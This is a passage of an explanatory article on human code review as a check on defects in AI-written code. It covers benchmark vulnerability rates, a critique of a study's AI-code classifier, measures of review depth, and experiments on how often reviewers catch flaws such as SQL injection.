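# Human code review as a safeguard against defects introduced by AI

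## How AI-written code reaches a human reviewer

In code review, a person reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks the author questions, and either approves the change or sends it back. For most of the practice's fifty-year history, both the author and the reviewer were people. AI tools now write much of the code that enters software projects, and sometimes no one reads that code before the reviewer does. The reviewer is often the last person who can catch a mistake before users run the code.

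A reviewer can approve a change after studying it for an hour or only glancing at it, and the project's records may look the same either way. Review depth means how thoroughly the reviewer examined the change, as distinct from whether anyone recorded an approval. The worry is that shallow review lets more defects escape detection, and that those defects then stay in the code longer, where attackers can exploit them, and spread to other programs.

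### The path of one change

Suppose a developer wants a web application to import data from archive files that its users upload. The developer asks a coding agent, an AI program that can read and edit a project's files and run commands, to add this feature. Such requests describe what the software should do and often don't mention security. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that the agent then has to choose how to handle untrusted input.

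The agent reads the relevant files, edits some of them, and often writes and runs a few tests. The developer can follow every edit or do something else. The agent or the developer then saves the work as a commit, a set of edits stored in the project's history with a name, an email address, a time and a short message.

The next step is the pull request, a proposal to add the commits to the project. Opening one usually triggers the project's automatic tests, which check whether the program behaves as the people who wrote them expected. An importer that handles ordinary archives will pass these tests even if a malicious archive can make it write files outside the proper folder. This step doesn't require anyone to look at the code or the test results.

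The pull request page shows which lines the change adds and removes. A reviewer can comment on any of them, ask for corrections or approve the change. Many projects block merging, the step that puts the change into the main code, until somebody has approved it. Without such a rule, anyone with write access can merge the change unread, including the developer who asked for it, and can often skip the pull request. After the merge, the project builds a release and ships it, and nobody has to read the code again.

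A person may read an AI-written change while the agent works, before the pull request opens, during review, or months later when something breaks. A project's settings can enforce only the approval at review, and an approval does not prove that anyone read the code. The volume of code also makes reading harder. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic compiler project to which the company's AI model, Claude, contributed 3,957 commits and nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They think it unlikely that people thoroughly review all the code that arrives at such a rate.

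### Who counts as the author

Line completion is the oldest form of AI coding help. As a developer types, a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. The commit lists only the developer as its author, even when accepted suggestions make up most of the code.

In a co-written change, the developer describes a step, the tool edits the files, and the developer corrects the result or asks for more. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, describe this as a move from manual coding towards directing tasks. The developer usually remains the author on record. Some tools add a line to the commit message that names the tool as co-author, but the line doesn't show how much of the code the tool wrote. A commit that lists Claude as co-author may contain code that Claude wrote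 entirely, or the developer's own code with a few repairs by Claude.

In an agent-authored pull request, the agent makes the commits or opens the request, often under its own account, such as `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`. The record then lists the agent as the author. An agent cannot be held accountable for the code, so responsibility falls on whoever gave the instruction and whoever merged the result.

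This complicates the old rule that at least one reviewer must not be the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who instructed it can technically satisfy the rule by approving the pull request, unless the project or its hosting platform prevents that. The record would then list a separate author and reviewer, but the review would not be independent, because that requires a person who neither wrote the change nor directed the AI that wrote it.

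### From formal inspection to the pull request

Michael Fagan described the first well-documented form of code review at IBM in 1976. A Fagan inspection was a formal meeting with assigned roles. A moderator planned it and chose the participants, who studied the code beforehand. At the meeting, a reader paraphrased the code aloud, often from printed copies, while the others looked for defects and a recorder wrote them down. The author then corrected the defects, and the moderator checked the corrections. The code had to meet written criteria to enter an inspection and to leave it.

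Inspections found many defects, but they took several people's time at once. Most teams that review code now use a much lighter process, in which one or two colleagues look at the changed lines in a browser when it suits them and leave comments. Review is still mandatory in some fields, such as air traffic software.

Besides finding defects, review spreads knowledge of the code through a team, brings out better solutions, keeps the style uniform and makes more than one person responsible for what the team ships. Up to three-quarters of review comments concern maintainability, and fewer than 15% of the issues reviewers discuss relate directly to bugs. Shared understanding matters more when an AI tool wrote the change. A developer normally understands code they wrote by hand, so the reviewer becomes the second person who does. The reviewer of an agent-written change may be the only person who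 understands it, and if they skim it, the project may own code that nobody has understood.

### Defects, vulnerabilities and a line in hysteria2

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) uses "defect" to mean any fault in code that violates correctness, logic, performance or design, even if it doesn't expose the program to outside threats. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit.

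Liu and colleagues give an example that sits close to the border. In hysteria2, an open-source project, a commit by GitHub Copilot added this line of Python to stop a system service:

`subprocess.run("systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service 2>/dev/null", shell=True)`

The setting `shell=True` makes Python pass the whole text to the operating system's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some characters have special meanings in a shell, such as the semicolon, which separates commands. Here the text is fixed, so an attacker can't insert anything, and the line is not exploitable by itself. But if someone later changed the line to let users supply the service name, a user could type a name, a semicolon and a second command, and the server would run both commands.

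Security specialists call that attack command injection. It is listed as CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. A CVE identifies one disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. *Zombie CVEs*, a post by the security tool vendor Checkmarx, gives the example of CVE-2023-29159, a flaw in the Python web framework Starlette that involved file paths leading outside the intended folder. The hysteria2 line fits a CWE type, but it would merit a CVE only if someone found a version of it that an attacker could exploit.

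Static analysis tools inspect code without running it, largely by matching it against rules. A simple rule for `shell=True` flags the hysteria2 line whether or not a user's text can reach it, so this kind of warning is weaker evidence than a working attack. Liu and colleagues ran their tools on each file before and after a commit, and attributed a warning to the commit only if it was new and fell on a line the commit had changed.

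A later commit removed `shell=True` from hysteria2 and passed the command as a list of words, which Python runs without a shell. Liu and colleagues credit that fix to a human developer in their text but call it Copilot-assisted in a caption.

### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured AI's share of all new code, and the available figures measure different things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this statement and a survey by Sonar, a maker of code analysis tools. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Xia and Miller cite Microsoft's figure of close to 30%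 of its codebase.

Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Projects reject some pull requests, so these percentages describe what reviewers receive rather than what projects accept.

### How often the code is vulnerable

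The most realistic tests put an agent inside a real project and ask it to write a feature that people once got wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark this way in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. They found commits that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects, went back to the version before each fix, and removed the feature that contained the flaw. The agent must write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the flaw is back. The 186 tasks cover 79 CWE types, in projects that average 236,000 lines. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, 57% of solutions worked, and 11.8% of all solutions both worked and were secure.

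Newer models do better on both measures. In September 2026 the security vendor Endor Labs published results for models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own extension of SusVibes. Ilya Kabanov of the research company The Weather Report had earlier tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on SusVibes, and his results appeared as Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*. Checkmarx paid for that study. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Wu and colleagues built a separate benchmark, LSCBench, with 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages.

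| Source | Model | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Endor Labs | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Kabanov, for Checkmarx | Four models | 83–95% | 24–36% | 65–75% |
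| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

The last column matters most for review, because code that fails its tests is less likely to reach a reviewer. In Endor Labs' runs, the share of working solutions that were vulnerable fell from 68% to 57% between two versions of Fable. But the newer version produced working code for many more tasks, so the number of working but vulnerable solutions that reviewers would have to catch rose from about 41 to about 50 per hundred tasks.

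In one LSCBench run, Kimi K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports archives. It read eleven files for context, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The code read uploaded files with a loader that creates whatever program objects a file names, so an attacker could choose which objects to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the safe version of the loader. To catch the flaw in Kimi K3's code, a reviewer would have had to notice that one name, `SafeConstructor`, was missing.

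AI-written code contains some types of weakness far more often than others. Across the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure, compared with under 1% of attempts at tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. The need for a bounds check is evident from the line that needs it, but which data a page may reveal is a matter of policy that may appear in neither the request nor the surrounding code. A reviewer who knows the application can supply that knowledge, but only by considering how people will use the feature as well as the changed lines.

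Asking a model for secure code helps, but how much is uncertain. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on LSCBench from 24.7% to 46.2%, whereas Lagonsin reports that a similar reminder raised the scores of Kabanov's models by only 1 to 8 percentage points. The two tests used different models, tasks and wording.

None of these percentages is a rate for everyday code, because the benchmark builders chose features with a known flaw in their history. Checkmarx concedes that the vulnerable way is the natural way to build these features and that the rate for ordinary code is probably lower. The scores also don't show that AI does worse than people, since a human programmer had first written every feature in SusVibes with the flaw in it.

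The measured rate is much lower in ordinary commits. Liu and colleagues found new security warnings in 5,142 of 302,579 AI-attributed commits to public projects, or about 1.7%. That count includes lines nobody can exploit, like the one in hysteria2, and omits flaws that no rule describes, such as a missing permission check. Many of the commits probably had nothing to do with security. The benchmarks are better evidence of how models handle security-sensitive features, but the rate of security flaws in everyday work remains unknown.

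### Telling AI-written code from human code

To study AI-written code in real projects, researchers first have to identify which code an AI tool wrote. One method is to search commit records for explicit traces. Liu and colleagues look for the account names, email addresses and author names of known agents, and for co-author lines in commit messages. They checked by hand a random sample of 100 commits found this way. One was no longer available, and the other 99 had been correctly identified.

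That check shows that the method seldom labels a commit wrongly, but it doesn't measure how much AI-written code the method misses. Line completion and code pasted from a chat window usually leave no trace, and developers can delete a co-author line. Xia and Miller, who also identify AI commits by names, emails and signatures, studied 182 projects selected for sustained agent activity. The average project had about 170 commits with an AI trace and 1,861 that they classed as human, so traced commits made up roughly 8% of the combined total. Developers in Sonar's survey estimated AI's share of their code at 42%. The two populations differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gap of that size suggests that a good deal of AI-written code was classed as human. If so, comparisons between the groups will tend to understate any difference between AI-written and human-written code.

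The other method is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to guess from style whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code. In more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java, Cotroneo and colleagues found AI-generated code simpler and more repetitive than human code, with a narrower vocabulary and more unused constructs and leftover debugging code. A classifier can assess code that carries no other trace of AI use. But it mislabels some human code as AI-generated and some AI-generated code as human, since people also write short, plain functions and developers rework what a tool gives them. The models in that study, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, are several generations old, and a classifier trained on their output may do worse on the code that agents submit now.

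## The study that linked shallow review to longer-lived defects

In December 2025, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent released *AI Code in the Wild*, a study of AI-written code in popular open-source projects. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues present the worry about shallow review as a finding, writing that "when review is shallow, AI-introduced defects persist longer", stay exposed to the network and spread. The paper has no measurements to support this. The study also relies throughout on a classifier that labelled more than a quarter of human-written test files as AI, which weakens the findings that are supported with data.

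### What Wang and colleagues collected

Wang and colleagues chose the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. For each commit from January 2022 to mid-2025, they saved the versions of every changed file from before and after the commit. They also gathered more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs by searching GitHub and similar sites for CVE numbers and related words, then checking the results by hand. They paired each piece of vulnerable code with its repaired version.

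Their classifier then labelled the code as human or AI. They apparently took an AI label on the vulnerable version to mean that AI introduced the flaw, and an AI label on the repaired version to mean that AI fixed it. These labels don't establish who introduced a flaw. If a person wrote a faulty line in 2019 and an AI tool rewrote the code around it in 2024, the sample could get an AI label even though the person introduced the flaw. To find a defect's origin, a researcher has to trace the faulty line back to the commit that added it.

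Wang and colleagues describe collecting only code and vulnerability records, which leaves the bigger gap in the evidence for a claim about review. They mention no pull requests, reviewers, comments or approvals. Without such records, they could hardly have known which changes got a shallow review.

### Three claims about shallow review

The sentence in the abstract combines three propositions about what happens when people review AI-written changes shallowly:

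1. **Persistence:** AI-introduced defects stay in the code longer.
2. **Exposure:** these defects remain in places that attackers can reach over a network.
3. **Spread:** these defects reach more files and repositories.

Wang and colleagues don't say what they are comparing these defects with. It could be AI-introduced defects in carefully reviewed changes, which would make this a claim about review, or human-introduced defects in changes that got an equally shallow review, which would make it a claim about AI authorship. The difference matters to a project with limited time for review, because if only the claim about review is true, the project has no reason to give AI-written changes more attention than others.

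Wang and colleagues never define review depth, and they give no figures for how long defects lasted or how far they spread at different depths. They compare how often attackers could exploit AI-labelled and human-labelled vulnerabilities over a network, but don't divide either group by how closely anyone reviewed the code.

In their discussion, they argue that review capacity doesn't automatically grow with AI's output and that larger AI-written patches tend to get more superficial scrutiny. Both points are plausible, but they offer no data on patch size or scrutiny. Elsewhere, they credit stronger review and static analysis for a fall in AI-introduced vulnerabilities at the end of 2024, but their only evidence is the fall itself. AI-made fixes declined at the same time, which stricter review would not obviously explain.

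They also found near-identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which complicates the claim about spread. They suggest that shared AI models are the cause. If a model writes the same flaw for many developers, careful review in one project doesn't stop the flaw from appearing in others.

Wang and colleagues promised to release their complete dataset, which might have filled these gaps. As of December 2026, no release or later version of the paper appears to have done so. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey from September, found that none of the released datasets it covered recorded whether a person or an AI tool wrote each code sample. Tencent's *How Safe Is AI-Generated Code?*, an article on what seems to be the same research, recommends mandatory human review but has no figures on review depth.

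### How the classifier labels code

Wang and colleagues started with seven existing detectors of AI-generated content, dropped two that performed badly and combined the other five. Detectors designed for ordinary prose are a risky basis for identifying AI-generated code. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) tested five such detectors and found that they performed poorly on code, which differs from natural language in syntax and style.

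The combined classifier works in two steps. It first runs the detector whose AI labels were most often right. If that detector's confidence is above 0.9, the classifier labels the code as AI and stops. Otherwise it averages the scores of all five detectors and counts the lead detector twice:

score = (2 × lead detector's score + sum of the other four scores) / 6

The classifier labels code as AI if its average score is at least 0.53, and as human otherwise. Suppose the most precise detector gives a file 0.4 and the other two give it 0.6 each. The average is 0.533, so the classifier labels the file as AI even though the most precise detector scored it below the threshold.

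Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on the 70% of their benchmark that they had held out. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that were right, was 0.718. Its recall, the share of AI-written files that it identified, was 0.722. Its precision, the share of AI labels that were right, was 0.716.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method without each step, and the results don't fit their description of it. With only the first step, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.012, which means that step caught only about 0.6% of the AI-written code. Removing it should therefore change very little, and should never increase the number of AI labels, because the first step can only add them. Yet when they removed it, recall rose from 0.722 to 0.997 and accuracy fell to about 0.506. Either they changed something else in that test, such as the weights, or the rule they published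 isn't quite the one they used.

### What the errors do to the results

The test set had equal amounts of human-written and AI-written code, so the published scores are enough to work out how often the classifier mislabels human code as AI. With 1,000 files of each kind, a recall of 0.722 means the classifier labels 722 of the AI-written files correctly. An accuracy of 0.718 means it labels 1,436 of the 2,000 files correctly, so 714 of those must be human-written. It therefore labels the other 286 human-written files, or 28.6%, as AI. That makes 722 of its 1,008 AI labels correct, or 71.6%, which matches the published precision.

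Wang and colleagues report that AI wrote 25.42% of the Java files in their sample. But at the error rate measured in testing, the classifier would label 28.6% of files as AI-written even if people had written all of them. The Java figure is therefore not evidence that any of those files contained AI-written code.

A standard correction exists for this problem. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used it when they estimated AI's share of Python functions on GitHub. The labelled share contains AI-written files that the classifier caught and human-written files that it mislabelled, so:

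true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For TypeScript, which had the highest reported share, this gives (45.43 − 28.6) / (72.2 − 28.6), or about 39%. Applying the same correction to other figures in *AI Code in the Wild* gives these results:

| Files | Reported AI share | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.43% | 39% |
| C# | 45.36% | 38% |
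| JavaScript, PHP and HTML | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.33% | −3% |
| Java | 25.42% | −7% |
| Test code | 22.31% | −14% |
| Configuration and data | 9.65% | −43% |

A negative share is impossible, so the classifier's error rate on those files must be lower than it was in the test. For configuration and data files, that rate can't be much above 9.65%. The error rate evidently varies by file type, and the corrected figures show how sensitive the results are rather than how much code AI wrote.

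The human-written test files date from 2008 to 2010, and people's code has changed since then, partly because many projects now use automatic formatters. The classifier's error rate on modern human-written code could therefore be higher or lower than 28.6%. Those files also can't have included TypeScript, which didn't exist until 2012, so nobody had measured the classifier's false alarms on the language with the highest share in the study.

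Differences between languages may therefore reflect the classifier's errors as much as the use of AI. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their detector's false-alarm rate in the worst language was about ten times its overall rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the low figures for Java and C to developers' caution in systems where errors have serious consequences. But the figures would also be low if their classifier less often mistook human-written Java and C for AI-written code.

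Their figures for 2022 are even harder to believe. They report that AI's "contribution" stayed between 60% and 68% throughout the year, even though ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November. They don't reconcile these figures with the much lower file shares they give for each language. If the contribution is a share of files, the correction raises it to between 72% and 90%. Daniotti and colleagues put AI's share of new Python code in the US at around 5% in 2022, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The two studies cover different code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

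These errors would also make it hard to compare defects by author, even with good records of review. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 files. At the test error rates, the classifier would label 72 of them as AI-written, along with 257 of the 900 human-written files. About 78% of the files labelled as AI-written would be human-written. If AI-introduced defects lasted 100 days longer on average than human-introduced ones, the two labelled groups would differ by only about 18 days, assuming the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to how long a defect lasted.

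That assumption may be wrong, in which case the errors could create a difference instead of hiding one. A classifier that relies on the simple, repetitive style that Cotroneo and colleagues found in AI-generated code will tend to misclassify people's routine code as AI-generated. Routine code probably recurs across projects more often than unusual code, whoever wrote it, so defects in the "AI" group could appear to spread further for that reason alone.

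Better detectors are possible. Xu and colleagues set their detector to mislabel about 1% of human-written files, and it mislabelled 0.55% to 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. In their main test, at the 1% setting, it detected 48% of the files containing AI-written code. In the example of 1,000 files, about 84% of its AI labels would be right, compared with 22% for Wang and colleagues' classifier. Xu and colleagues caution that these results are an upper bound on how well it would do in practice. It also performed poorly when an AI tool had written only a small part of a file, which is common in real projects.

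A good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested two published code detectors on solutions to 18 programming problems, and both labelled almost everything as AI-written. Djire argues that detectors become obsolete as the models that write code change. The experiment is weak evidence of that, because it was small and most of the code came from older tools such as StarCoder and Code Llama. It does show that a detector can fail badly on code unlike the code its developers tested it on.

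### Findings that contradict each other

Wang and colleagues also report contradictory results on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes. In one section, the share of vulnerabilities that AI introduced exceeds the share that it fixed in every language, by amounts ranging from 0.4 percentage points in Rust to 7.6 in C#. In a later section, they follow the same two rates over time and report the reverse. AI's fix rate was 3 to 5 points above its introduction rate in 2022, and they describe it as higher for most of 2023 and again at the end of 2024.

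Adding up the cases by language or by year should give the same overall balance, so the two results can hardly both be right for the same set of vulnerabilities. The figures in Tencent's article support the later section. Human-written code replaced AI-generated code in 3–5% of fixes, and the reverse happened in 9.4%. Cases in which AI wrote both versions cancel out, so AI fixed more vulnerabilities than it introduced, by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points. But the classifier's errors could produce numbers this small, since a minor edit can push a file's score across the threshold.

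The abstract also conflicts with the results on where developers use AI. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues write that AI-written code concentrates in tests, documentation and other routine code, while core logic remains mostly human-written. In their results, the AI share is higher for core logic (34.45%) than for tests (22.31%).

### What evidence each claim would need

To test any of the three propositions, researchers would need to know who wrote each change and how closely someone reviewed it. They should measure review depth before they know whether the change contains a defect, because knowing may bias their assessment of the review. They would also need human-written changes with both shallow and careful reviews, to separate the effect of review from that of AI authorship.

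Liu and colleagues identified AI-written changes by explicit traces in commit records, which is probably better than using a classifier with many false alarms. Traces miss many AI-written changes. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found that searching for bot accounts alone undercounts the use of Claude Code by a factor of 30. But when AI-written changes are a small minority, missed cases distort a comparison less than false alarms do. In the example of 1,000 files, a method that found only 10 of the 100 AI-written files and mislabelled no human ones would still show about 91 days of the 100-day difference, if those 10 files were typical.

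To measure how long defects persist, researchers would need the dates when each one entered and left the code, and would have to include defects that are still there. Wang and colleagues' vulnerability collection contains only flaws that someone found and fixed, so it omits those that have lasted longest without anyone noticing. Researchers should also compare defects merged at about the same time. By mid-2025, a flaw that a person wrote in 2010 could have lasted fifteen years, while one from GitHub Copilot could have lasted about four at most.

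Defects that escape careful review may also stay in the code longer, on average, than those that escape shallow review, because careful review removes the obvious defects and the rest tend to be hard to spot. A study that compared only lifetimes could conclude that careful review does harm. To avoid this error, researchers would have to count how many defects escaped as well, or compare defects that are equally hard to find.

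To measure each defect's exposure, researchers would need to establish whether network input can reach it in the running software and how long people kept using the vulnerable version. They would then need to compare shallow and careful reviews of similar components. For example, if a project reviews its web pages less closely than its database code, its shallowly reviewed defects will be more exposed simply because web pages face the network.

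To study how defects spread, researchers would have to find later copies of each defect and work out where they came from. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes combining records of which tool wrote the code with clone detection, which searches for near-copies, to trace flawed code across projects even after developers have modified it. Researchers would also need to distinguish copied flaws from flaws that two developers got separately from the same model. Better review in the first project could have kept a copied flaw out of the second, but if the model wrote the flaw separately for each project, only the second project's own review could have kept it out.

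## What makes a review deep, and how many vulnerabilities reviewers catch

A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will miss many vulnerabilities, because the evidence for them is elsewhere in the program or the flaw is a missing check. A deep review therefore also involves reading related code and looking for missing checks. Even attentive reviewers miss many vulnerabilities. In an experiment with human-written code, about a third of reviewers missed a textbook vulnerability, and nearly four-fifths missed a less familiar one. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent rates for AI-written code.

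### The steps of a deep review

Take a pull request in which an agent adds a page to a company's staff website, where employees can look up how many vacation days they have left. The code has three defects. It inserts whatever the user types into a database query, it doesn't check whether the user may see the record, and it misspells a variable's name in the part that handles errors. A deep review of this change has six steps:

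1. Understand the intent. The reviewer finds out what the page is for and who may use it, and learns that employees may see only their own records.
2. Read the changed lines. The reviewer checks that each line does what it should.
3. Trace the input. The reviewer follows the employee number from the web address, which any user can edit, to the database query that uses it.
4. Check the surrounding code. The reviewer looks at the unchanged code that the new page depends on, and at how similar pages work.
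5. Run the change. The reviewer tries the page with ordinary input, with malformed input and as different users.
6. Ask what is missing. The reviewer thinks of checks, limits and tests that the change ought to contain.

The first defect is an SQL injection, named after the language in which programs query databases. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, used this example in an experiment:

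`"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"`

The program places the employee number between two quotation marks. An attacker who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every employee's record instead of one. A reviewer who knows the pattern may spot it at step 2, but has to trace the input to be sure an attacker controls it. If the new page calls an older function that builds the query, the changed lines look harmless, and the reviewer finds the flaw only by following the input into that function.

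The permission check is missing, so there is no faulty line for the reviewer to notice. A reviewer who knows from step 1 that vacation records are private can look for the check at step 6. At step 4, the reviewer might see that every other page on the site begins with a permission check. Running the page exposes the flaw only if the reviewer logs in as one employee and requests another employee's record.

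The misspelled variable is the easiest of the three to catch and usually the least dangerous. A careful reader can see it at step 2. Running the program also reveals it, but in a language such as Python, only when the program reaches that line. Because this one is in the error-handling code, the page will work in an ordinary test and crash the first time something goes wrong.

Many reviewers of AI-authored pull requests say they take several of these steps. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 respondents (62.5%) said they run the code themselves or check things like tests, business logic, edge cases and security more deeply, because AI-generated code can look clean and still be wrong. Almost as many (119) said they ask for information about intent and responsibility, such as a person's reasons for the change and a clear human owner. These answers don't show how often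 respondents do this work or how many defects it finds.

### Measures of depth and how they mislead

Project records rarely show which steps a reviewer took, so researchers rely on indirect measures. The simplest is the share of changes reviewed, which doesn't measure depth. It can also understate the amount of review, because reviews can go unrecorded. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review, and dropped both projects from their study.

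The number of independent reviewers depends on who qualifies as one, though it seems a stricter measure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests written by agents with those written by humans. The agents' work got more independent review if the developer who had invoked the agent counted as a reviewer, and less if that developer counted as the author. A high count can also be a sign of risky code. In the Chromium browser project, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after researchers allowed for file size. Braz and colleagues note that this contradicts other studies, which associated more reviewers with better security. Difficult files may attract more reviewers, which could explain the Chromium result.

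Time per line is a closer measure of effort, and a common guideline is to review no more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the 207-line archive importer that Kimi K3 wrote in the LSCBench test would take about an hour. But reviewers don't record how long they read, so McIntosh and colleagues used the time between a change's upload and its approval. They acknowledge the weakness of this method. If a reviewer ignores a change for three days and then approves it at a glance, the review appears slow and careful. Short times are more reliable evidence, since a reviewer can't have spent an hour on a change approved ten minutes after its upload.

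The number of comments per thousand lines measures how much reviewers discussed a change, but not what they discussed. A reviewer can leave ten comments on names and formatting and overlook an SQL injection vulnerability. Braz and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned potential security flaws. Good code may draw few comments even when someone reads it closely, and a large generated file can add thousands of lines to a change, which lowers the comment rate even if reviewers discussed the change at length. Agarwal and colleagues warn that comments by bots can inflate the apparent effort, so researchers also have to remove them.

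The last common measure of review depth is whether anyone ran the code. Gerrit, a widely used review tool, has a separate score for this, which a person or an automated test system can give. A passing score from an automated system doesn't mean anyone tested the code the way an attacker would.

### Review depth and defects after release

McIntosh and colleagues tested whether two of these measures, review coverage and participation, predict how many defects reach users. They studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which process images and 3D graphics. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They compared these counts with the components' review histories, controlling for size, earlier defects, number of occasional contributors and several other factors.

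Components with higher review coverage tended to have fewer defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.1.0, developers still fixed defects in 131 of the 1,175 fully reviewed components (11%), compared with 56 of the 162 that were not fully reviewed (35%). In Qt 5.0.0 the shares were 18% and 23%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in a direct test.

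To see why fully reviewed components still had defects, the researchers looked for signs of shallow review. They measured how many changes only the author had approved, how many were approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and how many drew no comments from another person. VTK had too few fully reviewed components for this analysis. In the other three releases, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. Self-approval predicted defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and fast approval only in Qt 5.1.0.

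The largest estimate was for self-approval. The model predicted five additional defects in a typical Qt 5.0.0 component where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. The researchers rounded every fraction up, so the unrounded figure could be only a little above four. They also couldn't separate the effect of review from other problems in a neglected component, where the authors may be as careless as the reviewers.

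McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a longer version of this work, also links quality to reviewers' expertise in the code they review. These results are good evidence that shallow review and defects occur together. They are weaker evidence about vulnerabilities, because the researchers counted defects of all kinds, and a component with few reported defects can still contain an undiscovered flaw.

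### Detection rates in experiments

Researchers need code with known vulnerabilities to measure what share of them reviewers catch. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand for security. The application contained seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's site makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

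None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some found more partly because they flagged more. Braz and colleagues say the results show relatively low effectiveness.

Their own experiment was closer to everyday review, because they didn't tell participants at the start that the study concerned security. The 146 participants, most of them working developers, reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. Each participant got one of two versions at random. One contained the SQL injection above. The other accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that gave wrong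 results in an unusual case.

| Defect | Reviewers who found it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 | 21% |
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 | 52% |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked number, but its counts make 21%.)

The two vulnerabilities have the same cause, a failure to check input, and a similar remedy. The most likely reason for the gap is that SQL injection looks familiar. Participants who found it often said it was common and easy to notice. To find the other flaw, participants had to imagine what a user might do with a negative number.

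Participants who found the ordinary bug were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. Many read closely enough to catch the bug but still missed the vulnerability, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of the misses. Participants who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code, did better. Years of professional experience and the length of the review made no significant difference.

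The rates were probably higher because the researchers excluded people who left no comments or admitted that they hadn't taken the task seriously, and such people also approve changes in real projects. The task was also simpler than much real work, since the changed lines contained everything a participant needed to find either vulnerability. On the other hand, none of the participants knew the program, whereas reviewers in a real team often do. Sixty of the 146 still hadn't found the vulnerability in their code after the researchers warned them that it contained one.

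### Which vulnerabilities escape

Planted flaws are few and chosen by researchers. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real security defects in Chromium OS, an operating system that requires every change to be reviewed. They searched review comments for 105 security-related keywords and checked the results by hand, which gave 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a security defect. They then traced security bugs fixed later back to the changes that introduced them, which gave 374 reviews that had let a defect through.

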